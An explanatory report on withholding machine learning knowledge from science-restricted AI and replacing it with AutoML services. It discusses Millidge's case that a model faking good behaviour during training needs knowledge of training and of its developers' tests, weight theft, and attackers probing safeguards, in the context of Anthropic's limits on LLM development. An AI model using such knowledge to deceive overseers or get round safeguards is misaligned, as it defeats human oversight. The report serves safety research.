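# Automated machine learning as a substitute for an AI's own model-building expertise

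## The proposal and why it arises

A science-restricted AI is one that its developers train on, or limit to, scientific and technical problems while leaving out chosen areas of knowledge. The idea comes from AI safety, and its appeal is that an AI might design drugs or materials without acquiring the knowledge that would make it dangerous. Developers might leave out machine learning (ML) knowledge, which is knowing how to design, train, debug and improve learned models. An AI without it would find it hard to improve itself or build other AI systems, but it would also lack a tool that much of modern science relies on. Its designers would have to supply trained models some other way, such as by connecting it to a model-building service, meaning any outside system that takes data and a prediction task and returns predictions or a trained model.

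### An AI that works only on science

The case for narrowing an AI's knowledge started with its knowledge of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged safety researchers to work more on powerful AI without "human models", meaning learned models of what people approve of or how they think. Its main argument is about checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and its overseers test it on invented city data and approve of the plans. If the AI has learned what people approve of, their approval is weak evidence, because a plan that only looks good may be easier to produce than one that is good. If the AI has learned about transit and nothing about its judges, a plan that looks good probably is good. The paper compares an AI that has learned what people approve of to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

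They also worry about bugs. An accurate model of people is most of what a system needs to manipulate them, so an engineering mistake in a system with such a model could do far more damage than the same mistake in a system that solves abstract puzzles. But they see difficulties with avoiding models of people, too. It is unclear how anyone would use an AI that proves theorems, or manufactures things atom by atom, to create a better future, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who wrote them.

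The following year, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a short recipe called "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, then use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes internally, to make sure that it isn't thinking about anything outside that sandbox. The hope is that a model with no detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking humans.

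Hubinger thinks the best STEM AI, pushed to the limit, would probably still acquire aims that conflict with people's. The safety case therefore depends on keeping the model's attention inside the sandbox, and Hubinger warns that even a model whose attention stays there could create other models whose attention does not.

STEM AI's admitted weakness is competitiveness, meaning whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Confining it to STEM rules out many of them. Hubinger answers that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic gains and cure major illnesses. That may be enough if those gains are the reason for building the AI, but not if the first advanced AI is supposed to help align the next one, that is, make its goals match what its makers intend. STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that cannot help with this, because its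 safety depends on its not thinking about humans at all. It might even make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

### Why leave out machine learning as well

STEM AI does not require developers to keep machine learning out of the training problems. A paper on how to train neural networks is mostly mathematics and engineering, so a filter aimed at knowledge of people would let it through. Leaving out ML knowledge therefore needs a separate argument, usually that an AI able to build models could build a better version of itself or other systems that nobody has checked.

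Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page from an online reference on AI safety, describes an AI that does not improve itself. Its builders use only algorithms they understand, run them on a very large computing cluster, watch the system continuously and do not let it modify itself. Such an AI might still be able to solve protein folding. Its overseers would keep the system they understood at the start, but they would give up whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that is. The page also points out that a ban on self-modification does not block every route to new abilities. People cannot rewire their brains, but they invented calculators, which let them do arithmetic in a way their brains do not. A model-building service would similarly extend an AI's abilities without modifying the AI, except that the designers would supply it deliberately.

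A commenter on the same page doubts that the ban achieves much, because an AI that designs new AI systems against its overseers' wishes is already out of their control. The commenter makes an exception for a world where AI improves itself so fast that a failure inside one project could become a catastrophe before anyone reacts. The value of withholding ML knowledge therefore depends heavily on that speed. Withholding it can limit the damage if control fails, but doesn't make control more reliable.

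The prospect is less speculative than when Hubinger wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. It also describes a test close to the skill at issue here, in which researchers give a model code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the same training faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that models still lag people in judging which goals are worth pursuing.

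Outside evaluators see the same trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to automating AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. How much this speeds up a leading company is harder to establish. METR had high access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

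AI systems that do science raise the concern directly, since they could also do AI research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends strict sandboxes for AI research agents, with no web access and no means of acquiring computing power. These sandboxes limit what an agent can access, but not what it knows. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that a stolen model, or one that copies itself elsewhere, could go on to improve itself or other systems. The sandbox would no longer constrain such a model, but any gap in its knowledge would remain, at least until someone filled it.

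Not everyone expects an AI to use the ability. Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have much the same reasons as humans to fear more capable systems, even its own improved successors. If he is right, an AI would be less likely to start runaway improvement by itself, but it could still build better models because a person told it to. Semafor reported a small survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts thought that automated AI research might set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of machines designing better machines. Twenty of the 25 called the risk severe and urgent.

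*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) gives a different argument for the same omission, mainly about deception. To fool its overseers, a model would need to know that it is a model in training, how training works and how people inspect it, and ML papers teach much of this. On that view, leaving ML out is worthwhile even if self-improvement never happens.

### What science would lose

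Scientists now routinely use trained models. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which learned to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins from a carefully assembled database of known structures. Reinhardt observes in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* that most uses of AI in science follow this pattern of gathering a meticulous dataset and then training a specialised model on it. A biologist can use AlphaFold's predictions without knowing how to build it, but a dataset on a different property of a different molecule needs a new model, which somebody has to build.

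Building a predictive model works roughly as follows. Suppose a chemist has measured how well 10,000 molecules dissolve in water and wants to predict the figure for unmeasured molecules. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. In training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the formula on molecules with known answers, measures how wrong the predictions are, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

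A model can do very well on its training examples by memorising them, so the chemist keeps some molecules out of training. Perhaps 1,000 of them form a validation set, which the chemist uses to compare candidate models, and another 1,000 form a test set, which nobody touches until the end. The chemist needs both because choosing a model is also a way of fitting the data. If the chemist tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best validation score, part of its lead is luck, so that score overstates how good the model is. Only held-out data, which played no part in training or choosing, gives a fair estimate of how the model will do on new molecules.

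Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, show how strictly researchers enforce this when an AI builds the model. They gave Claude Opus 5 the training examples with their answers and the test examples without them. The test answers were kept outside its sealed environment, and a separate program did the grading. They also barred it from starting with already trained models, since public data used to train those models might have included the test answers. Claude held back part of its training data to compute its own validation score, which matched the final test score only roughly.

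### The decisions an expert makes

Training itself is automatic. The expertise lies in the choices around it, and the chemist's problem shows where they fall.

The chemist must first frame the task by deciding whether to predict an exact solubility or just classify compounds as soluble or insoluble, and which errors would matter most. This step matters a great deal in practice. In *NatureBench*, Wang, Cheng and Zuo (2026) gave ten leading AI agents 90 tasks drawn from papers in the Nature family of journals, and found that the agents succeeded mostly by turning a scientific question into a familiar problem of predicting from labelled examples.

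Then the chemist turns the molecules into numbers, throws out faulty measurements, and makes sure that near-identical molecules don't land on both sides of the split between training and test data, which would make the test too easy. Next the chemist chooses a model, which can be anything from a straight-line fit to a large neural network. In tests by Wang and colleagues, poor choices of method accounted for 45.1% of the agents' failures, and too little computing power accounted for 24.4%. Specialists choose badly too. Ellington and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of seven deep learning models, five of them large and pretrained, beat simple baselines at predicting how single cells respond to perturbations.

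Tuning means choosing the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model's weights) or the depth of a decision tree. Checking means confirming that the result is real, by testing whether the model beats a trivial predictor that always guesses the average and whether answers from the test set have leaked into training. Diagnosing means finding out why a result is bad, or too good. The cause could be scarce data, wrong labels, a bug or a mistake in the framing, and the chemist has to return to a different earlier step for each.

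### Three substitutes for the expert

An AutoML pipeline is software that chooses, tunes and combines models for a dataset without an expert. Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically searches a set of permitted neural network designs, called the search space. A curated model library is a collection of pretrained models that people have chosen and documented for users to select from. Each takes over a different part of the chemist's job.

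| Decision | AutoML pipeline | Architecture search | Curated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the task | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user, within what the models can predict |
| Preparing data | Routine steps only | Mostly left to the user | User must match each model's input format |
| Choosing a model | Yes, within its search space | Yes, designs the network | Curators narrow the field, user picks |
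| Tuning | Yes | Partly; training settings may stay fixed | Mostly done in advance |
| Checking | Computes validation scores | Computes validation scores | Curators' tests, on their data |
| Diagnosing | Little | Little | Little |

Automation is strong in the middle rows. Framing and diagnosing stay almost entirely with the user, which in this arrangement is an AI that has never learned how models fail. Even the middle rows can require expert setup. Ellington and colleagues note that established tools such as AutoGluon, which combines many kinds of model, and Optuna, which automates tuning, typically require researchers to write the task-specific models and search limits before the automation starts. For a science-restricted AI, a person would have to do that work beforehand, or the service would have to include it.

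Nobody appears to have tested an AI that lacks ML knowledge together with a model-building service, though the parts have been studied separately. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models whose pretraining data they had filtered, but they removed knowledge relevant to biological threats rather than ML. On the service side, the experiment by Ellington and colleagues comes closest. Across 36 prediction tasks from published scientific papers, a single attempt by Claude Opus 5 typically closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial predictor and the published deep learning model, with a 30-minute limit on running its code and no specialised chips. It equalled or beat the published model on 12 of the tasks. But Claude Opus 5 knows machine learning thoroughly and wrote the training scripts itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well an AI without that knowledge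 could use such a service.

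## Deciding which machine learning knowledge to withhold

Machine learning ranges from fitting a straight line to training a language model on tens of thousands of chips, with no natural break in between. A designer who wants to withhold machine learning knowledge from a science-restricted AI therefore has to choose a cutoff. The more the designer withholds, the more ordinary science the AI loses and the more it depends on a model-building service.

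### Three possible boundaries

The narrowest boundary withholds only the engineering behind the largest language models, such as the software that splits one training run across thousands of chips. This would mainly affect scientific computing and do little harm to ordinary science, because people who simulate the climate or colliding galaxies also spread calculations over thousands of processors and write low-level chip routines, called kernels. The AI could still train the chemist's solubility model itself and would hardly need an automated machine learning service. But it would also still know how to train neural networks in general, which is most of what it needs to build a small AI system.

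A wider boundary withholds all knowledge of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The AI could not build or repair the networks that biologists use to find cells in microscope images, or those that chemists use to approximate the forces between atoms. It would also struggle with recent papers in these fields, whose methods sections describe such networks. It would still know regression, decision trees and why models are tested on held-out data, so it could fit a reasonable solubility model itself and check whether a network from the service had beaten it.

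The broadest option is to withhold all statistical learning, meaning any method that estimates a rule from data. This would remove regression, and with it the calibration curves that convert an instrument's reading into a concentration, the models epidemiologists use to separate the effect of smoking from that of age, and much of the analysis of clinical trials. The AI would have to send even a straight-line fit to the automated machine learning service, and it would judge the result poorly because it wouldn't know why a model that fits its data perfectly might still be wrong.

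| What the AI goes without | What science loses | What the AI can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier language-model engineering | Some large-scale computing | Train most scientific models itself |
| All deep learning practice | Networks for images, sequences and molecules; parts of the recent literature | Fit simpler models and check a service's results |
| All statistical learning | Regression, calibration, most analysis of noisy data | Theory, derivation, simulation from known laws |

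The middle boundary looks like the best compromise because it withholds a lot of knowledge and still leaves the AI able to check what a service returns. But it is hard to enforce.

### Why the middle boundary leaks

Suppose the chemist fits a straight-line model to the solubility data. The usual method is to choose the numbers *w* that make the total squared error as small as possible:

L(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

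Here xᵢ lists the properties of molecule i and yᵢ is its measured solubility. For a straight line, algebra gives the best *w* directly. For more complicated formulas scientists turn to numerical optimisation. Its simplest form is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

In machine learning, the step size η is called the learning rate. Training a neural network uses the same procedure, with a many-layered formula in place of w·x. Backpropagation computes ∇L efficiently through all the layers by applying the chain rule from calculus. Weather forecasters do essentially the same calculation, which they call the adjoint method, when they adjust a simulation's starting conditions until it matches the observations.

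Statistical physics overlaps with machine learning just as much. The Boltzmann distribution, p(x) = e^(−E(x)/T)/Z, gives the probability of finding a system at temperature T in state x, where E(x) is the state's energy and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists usually know E and want to find the likely states. Training a Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network, instead means starting with known states and adjusting E until they become likely. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work in this tradition.

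An AI with a good education in statistics, optimisation and physics already has most of the mathematics of deep learning. It lacks practical experience, such as knowing how to set a network's starting weights, which designs suit which data, when a larger network helps, and what to try when the error stops falling. People took a long time to learn this. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, but deep networks did not take over image recognition until 2012. An AI that can write and run code could repeat those experiments, probably much faster, especially if it can infer from the existence of a model-building service that learned models work. Withholding practical deep learning knowledge would therefore mostly delay the AI, and the delay would shrink as the AI got better at mathematics and programming.

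### Millidge's proposal

Millidge's *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* gives the fullest argument for removing ML from training data. Millidge thinks an AI would need to know five things to fake good behaviour during training. Only two of them, how the standard training algorithm works and roughly what the AI's own design is, are ML knowledge in the usual sense. The other three, such as how real use differs from training, are facts about the AI's own situation, and a filter aimed at engineering would miss most of them. A designer who fears deception therefore needs a different filter from one who fears self-improvement, though the two filters would overlap.

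The broadest and crudest version of the proposal, as Millidge describes it, removes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two AI safety discussion sites, along with the ML papers on the preprint server arXiv. Millidge guesses that this would catch about 80% of the relevant text, and would rather remove too much than too little, since the filter will miss some documents anyway. A commenter thinks that dropping whole sites is too crude to do much good, and would instead have a language model search for narrow topics such as how developers plan to test AIs for deception. Millidge accepts that a more targeted filter could work.

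Millidge answers four objections, one of which is that some safety plans rely on AI to help with alignment research, so the AI must know the subject. Millidge proposes filtering first, testing the resulting model, and teaching it alignment research only if it seems safe, while still withholding details such as the exact tests developers run. This objection hardly matters for a science-restricted AI, since nobody intends it to do alignment research.

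Another objection is that withholding ML papers might weaken an AI's general reasoning, since training on computer code seems to improve it and ML papers might do the same. Millidge would be surprised by a large loss, but only because the discussion sites contain little text, and is careful not to say the same of the ML papers. If the loss proved too large, Millidge suggests training on plausible but subtly wrong alignment text written by language models. Doing the same with ML text would be a bad idea for a scientific AI, which would then misread the results from its automated ML service.

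The least convincing objection to withholding machine learning knowledge is that good training data is running out. The withheld text would be a tiny part of datasets that run to trillions of words, and developers already remove text for other reasons, such as copyright.

A very capable AI could still work out whatever the filter removed. Millidge replies that nobody knows whether it would, and that filtering takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway. This reply is stronger for facts about how an AI is tested than for machine learning methods. An AI couldn't learn from physics which tests its developers run before release, but it could get most of the way to gradient descent from calculus and statistics. The proposal is therefore better suited to preventing deception than to preventing self-improvement.

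### A real boundary: the limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has drawn the narrow boundary in a commercial product, Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Vetted partners get the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The public version came with limits on "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing ML accelerators, which are specialised chips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it is unsure how serious that risk is. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the customers it most wanted to stop were also the most willing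 to break those terms.

At first, users could not tell when the limits applied. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original wording, under which Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively. Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or retraining a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives a figure of less than 5% of sessions on average for the visible safeguards but does not mention the hidden limits.

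Researchers objected at once, partly because the boundary was unclear. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) writes as the owner of a small travel app with a custom-trained reranker, a model that reorders search results. Until recently, only AI labs did this kind of work. If Claude gave bad advice on the project, Ready would not know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had been triggered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that much AI safety research is close to the same boundary. It also notes that users can't report mistaken blocks they never see, so a hidden limit could grow without anyone outside the company noticing.

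Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Probing is a real problem, because an attacker can send many versions of a request and keep the ones that draw no warning. A slightly worse answer from a hidden safeguard gives the attacker much less information.

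Since then, a request that triggers the limits goes to an older Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Software that calls Claude directly gets a refusal with a reason. The change seems to have made the limits less precise. The revised system card doesn't give the share of traffic affected, but a commenter on the *Thoughts* post reported being switched to the older model while checking the mathematics in a published ML preprint. Even so, a designer should prefer visible limits for a science-restricted AI. If a model-building service quietly returned weaker models whenever a request looked suspicious, an AI without ML knowledge could not tell sabotage from a hard problem, and the scientists relying on it would draw conclusions from bad predictions.

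The boundary has moved a little since June. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the blocked tasks as a narrow set. Its examples no longer include pretraining pipelines, but now include kernels for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic has also extended similar limits to Claude Opus 5.5, though not to Opus 5. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the limits should not affect the vast majority of ordinary ML work. According to *Refusals and fallback*, harmless ML work can still trigger them, but this is among the categories where Anthropic measures few mistakes. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

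The limits probably still apply to Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, highlight safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The refusals documentation did not list Fable 5.2 in late November, but this is little evidence that the limits were dropped, because the documentation also omits the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which it certainly has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the opening section of the new system card and those of earlier cards, and the limits appear in that section of the Fable 5 card.

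The same family of models openly trains neural networks for science. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 predicted which engineered viral shells would package their contents properly, to see whether its combined biology and ML skills could beat existing protein models. Another test compared its modelling and design of RNA sequences with the work of 57 people from the top of the US job market for ML in biology. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for improving the scores of ML models and for running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. A scientist using Fable 5 faces far more restrictions in biology than in ML, since Anthropic's help page warns that many requests about drug and molecular design will go to a weaker model.

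The narrow boundary keeps nearly all the ML that scientists want, so it also leaves the AI with the general skill of building models. The boundary also restricts only Anthropic's customers. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, objected that a lab worried about runaway self-improvement should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Removing the knowledge from the model would avoid that objection, since the developer would go without it too.

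### Methods of withholding

The Fable limits block requests but leave the knowledge in the model's weights, where anyone who gets round the block can use it. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Stealing them would also expose the model's knowledge of LLM engineering. Removing knowledge can protect it better, but how much better depends on when developers remove it.

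Filtering pretraining data is the earliest way to withhold knowledge from a model. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used an automated filter to remove documents related to biological threats, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat text, more than ten times the resistance of the best existing methods that work on finished models. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use the withheld facts when the prompt included them.

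Filtering whole documents suits ML poorly because ML knowledge is scattered through other fields' literature. A cell biology paper may spend one paragraph on the network that counted its cells, so a document filter must either discard the biology or let that paragraph through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They either let the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or replace them with a blank marker. In their tests, filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents did, with less damage to neighbouring subjects. The effect grew with model size, and their largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered model on medical text.

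A different approach trains the model on the material but controls where it stores what it learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside part of a model's weights for an unwanted subject, let text on that subject change only those weights, and deleted them after training. They tested this by removing biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the subject labels were wrong, their method balanced forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering the training data did. That advantage could matter for ML, where even an expert might be unsure whether a passage on optimisation counts as ML.

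Unlearning is applied after a model has finished training. It needs the least computation of the options and is often the only one still available, but it is also the weakest. Shilov and colleagues needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the biology knowledge their method had removed as to undo a standard unlearning technique. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier safeguards added after training have rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of deliberate retraining. A designer who expects someone to steal or modify the model should decide what to withhold before pretraining begins, because filtering can't be added later without training the model again.

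All of these experiments removed biological or medical knowledge, and apparently no published test has removed ML, so the results may not carry over. Knowledge of biological threats is a small specialism, so O'Brien and colleagues could remove it without noticeably harming the model's other abilities. ML shares its mathematics with statistics and physics, and much of its practical knowledge is in code, software manuals and programming forums that a filter built for research papers would miss. The medical experiment is the closest parallel, since medicine is also a large subject without clear boundaries. It suggests that filtering tokens could remove most of deep learning practice with tolerable damage to the model's knowledge of statistics. But medicine is largely a body of facts, which a model has to read somewhere, so anyone who removed ML would also have to test whether the model could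 work it out again from what it still knew.

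## Choosing a service for tables of data: fixed AutoML pipelines

Much scientific data comes as a table, with a row for each compound, patient or sample and a column for each measurement. For an AI that cannot build models itself, tables are the easiest kind of data to delegate. Software already automates most of the work, and researchers have compared the available products on hundreds of datasets. A fixed AutoML pipeline also appeals to a cautious designer because it can only return models from a list that its makers wrote beforehand. (Neural architecture search matters more for images and sequences.)

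### From a table to predictions

The user supplies a table and names the column to predict, called the target column. In the open-source package AutoGluon, this takes three lines of code, which its *Version 1.4.0* release notes show. The lines load the software, name the target column and the training file, and request predictions on a second file.

The software uses the target column to determine whether the task is regression (predicting a number) or classification (predicting a category). It sorts the other columns into numbers, categories, dates and text, and converts them all into a form the models can read. Then it tests candidate models by cross-validation, which divides the rows into equal parts called folds, often eight. With eight folds, each candidate trains on seven and predicts the eighth, and the process repeats until every fold has served as validation data. The software combines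 the candidates that did well and applies the combination to the new rows.

Cross-validation takes eight times as much training as the single validation set that the chemist used earlier, but it is worth doing. *TabArena*, a benchmark for models of tables (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), found that a single validation set greatly understated how well every model could do and favoured models that already had some averaging built in.

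### Choosing the algorithm and its settings together

A candidate consists of an algorithm and its hyperparameters. The two depend on each other, since a tree's maximum depth means nothing to a straight-line fit, so AutoML researchers treat them as one choice. They call it CASH, for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation:

(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over A ∈ 𝒜 and λ ∈ Λ_A of (1/K) Σₖ L(A_λ, D_train⁽ᵏ⁾, D_valid⁽ᵏ⁾)

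Here 𝒜 is the list of permitted algorithms, Λ_A is the set of permitted settings for algorithm A, and K is the number of folds. L is the loss, or error, on the validation fold D_valid⁽ᵏ⁾ after algorithm A with settings λ has trained on the remaining rows, D_train⁽ᵏ⁾. The formula picks the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss across the folds. Human expertise went into designing the search space, which consists of 𝒜 and the sets Λ_A.

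This problem has no algebraic solution, because the only way to learn a candidate's loss is to train it K times. The simplest approach is to try settings at random. Erickson and colleagues gave most algorithms one default configuration and 200 random ones.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to try next. It fits a cheap stand-in model, called a surrogate, to the settings already tried. For any untried setting the surrogate gives a predicted loss and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The optimiser then works out the expected improvement, which is how far below the best loss so far the new setting should land on average, counting a failure to improve as zero:

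EI(λ) = E[max(0, L_best − L(λ))]

The optimiser trains the candidate with the largest expected improvement, updates the surrogate and repeats until time runs out. Suppose the best loss so far is 0.64. One untried setting has a predicted loss of 0.63 with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.01, and another has 0.66 with an uncertainty of 0.10. If the uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the expected improvements are about 0.011 and 0.031. The optimiser therefore tries the second setting, because it might turn out much better even though its predicted loss is worse.

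The early AutoML systems concentrated on this search. Auto-WEKA (2013) posed the CASH problem and applied Bayesian optimisation to the algorithms in the WEKA toolkit. Auto-sklearn (2015) did the same for scikit-learn, but started from settings that had worked on similar datasets and combined the models it had tried. TPOT (2016) evolved whole sequences of preparation steps and models, keeping and mutating the best. AutoGluon focuses mostly on combining models instead. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) notes this when explaining why it used AutoGluon to predict faults in Scania trucks.

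### Stacking and weighted ensembles

Combining models helps because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their predictions are averaged.

AutoGluon combines models in layers, a method called stacking. It splits the training rows into folds, and each first-layer model predicts the rows in each fold after training on the other folds. These predictions become extra columns in the table, and a second layer of models trains on the enlarged table. A second-layer model can learn, for example, that the neural network's predictions tend to be too high for large molecules, and correct for it. If the first-layer models predicted rows they had trained on, one that had merely memorised the answers would look perfect, and the second layer would rely on it too heavily.

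The final step is a weighted average. AutoGluon sets the weights by greedy selection, starting with the best model and repeatedly adding whichever model most reduces the validation loss of the average. It may add the same model several times, and a model's weight is its share of the picks. Greedy selection can overfit the validation data. Erickson and colleagues found that the models with the largest weights were not always the best on the leaderboard, probably because the method favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

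Recent versions of AutoGluon mostly skip the search and train a fixed portfolio of models that worked well on earlier datasets. The "extreme" preset in version 1.4 beat the previous version's best setting in 88% of comparisons on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. According to the release notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0*, the new "extreme" preset beats version 1.5's in 67% of comparisons and trains 27 times faster.

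A fixed AutoML pipeline can skip some of its models without the user asking. *FLOATBench* (2026), a benchmark for fatigue in floating wind turbines, ran an older AutoGluon "extreme" preset on about 41,500 training rows. Three of the preset's models had a limit of 10,000 rows, so AutoGluon didn't train them and built its ensemble from the others. An engineer reading the logs would notice this, but an AI unfamiliar with those models might not, so the service should report in plain words which models it left out and why.

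### A small example by hand

Suppose the chemist has measured the solubility of 300 compounds. The chemist keeps 60 as a test set and gives the other 240 to a pipeline, which uses three folds of 80 to keep the arithmetic short. The target is the base-10 logarithm of solubility in moles per litre. The candidates are a linear regression, a small neural network and gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors left by those before it. All the numbers are invented. The loss is the mean squared error:

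| Candidate | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The CASH formula would return only the trees. But the network did better on fold 2, so a mixture of the two might beat either alone.

Mixing two models helps more when their errors overlap less. If the trees are wrong by a and the network by b on some compound, their average is wrong by (a + b)/2, and its squared error is (a² + b² + 2ab)/4. Suppose the product ab averages 0.45 over the 240 compounds. The average of the two models then has a loss of (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.90)/4, or 0.59, which is better than the trees' 0.64. The linear model's errors overlap more with the others', with the product averaging 0.60 for the trees and 0.70 for the network. Mixing it equally with the trees gives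 a loss of (0.64 + 1.00 + 1.20)/4, or 0.71, which is worse than the trees alone. Greedy selection therefore adds the network.

The third pick is a second copy of the trees, which gives (4 × 0.64 + 0.81 + 4 × 0.45)/9 = 0.57, compared with 0.63 for a second copy of the network and 0.66 for the linear model. No fourth pick improves on 0.57, so the selection stops with weights of 2/3 for the trees, 1/3 for the network and zero for the linear model.

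To predict a new compound, the pipeline uses the three versions it kept of each model, one per fold. The tree versions predict −3.3, −3.1 and −3.2, which average −3.2. The network versions predict −2.5, −2.8 and −2.5, which average −2.6. The final prediction is 2/3 × (−3.2) + 1/3 × (−2.6) = −3.0, or one millimole per litre.

Finally, the chemist tests the ensemble on 60 compounds that were not used to build it. The loss is 0.66, which is worse than the 0.57 on the validation folds, as expected. Always guessing the average would give a loss of about 4. A loss of 0.66 means a typical error of 0.81 on the log scale, or a factor of about 6.5 in solubility. A science-restricted AI could understand that factor and decide whether it is good enough for its purpose, even if it didn't know what a boosted tree was.

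### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model makes most of this procedure unnecessary. It is a neural network trained on a very large number of tables, and it can predict on a new one without further training. The chemist passes it the 240 measured compounds and the new ones together, and it fills in the missing values in a single calculation. TabPFN, which appeared in 2022, established the approach but could handle only about 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the September 2026 version accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. TabICL, a rival line of models, reduced the computation needed for large tables by compressing each row into a single list of numbers before comparing rows.

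Most of these models learn from artificial tables. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recent model in the TabICL tradition was trained. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, assigns the columns and the target to points in it, and links the points with random functions, such as small neural networks or groups of decision trees. It then generates rows and adds the faults of real data, such as instrument noise, rounding and values missing for a reason. It discards tables whose target a simple model cannot predict at all, along with many whose target is too easy to predict. The network receives some rows with their target values and predicts the values for the rest, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Training the largest version took about 11,600 GPU hours, and there are separate versions for regression and classification.

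In effect the network learns to do a statistical calculation that would otherwise be very hard. If φ stands for the unknown process that produced a table D, the ideal prediction for a new row x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

This averages the predictions of every possible process, weighted by how well each explains the data. The artificial tables determine which processes count as plausible to begin with. Internally, the network seems to do something simpler. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that quite different foundation models all predict by comparing the new row with similar labelled rows.

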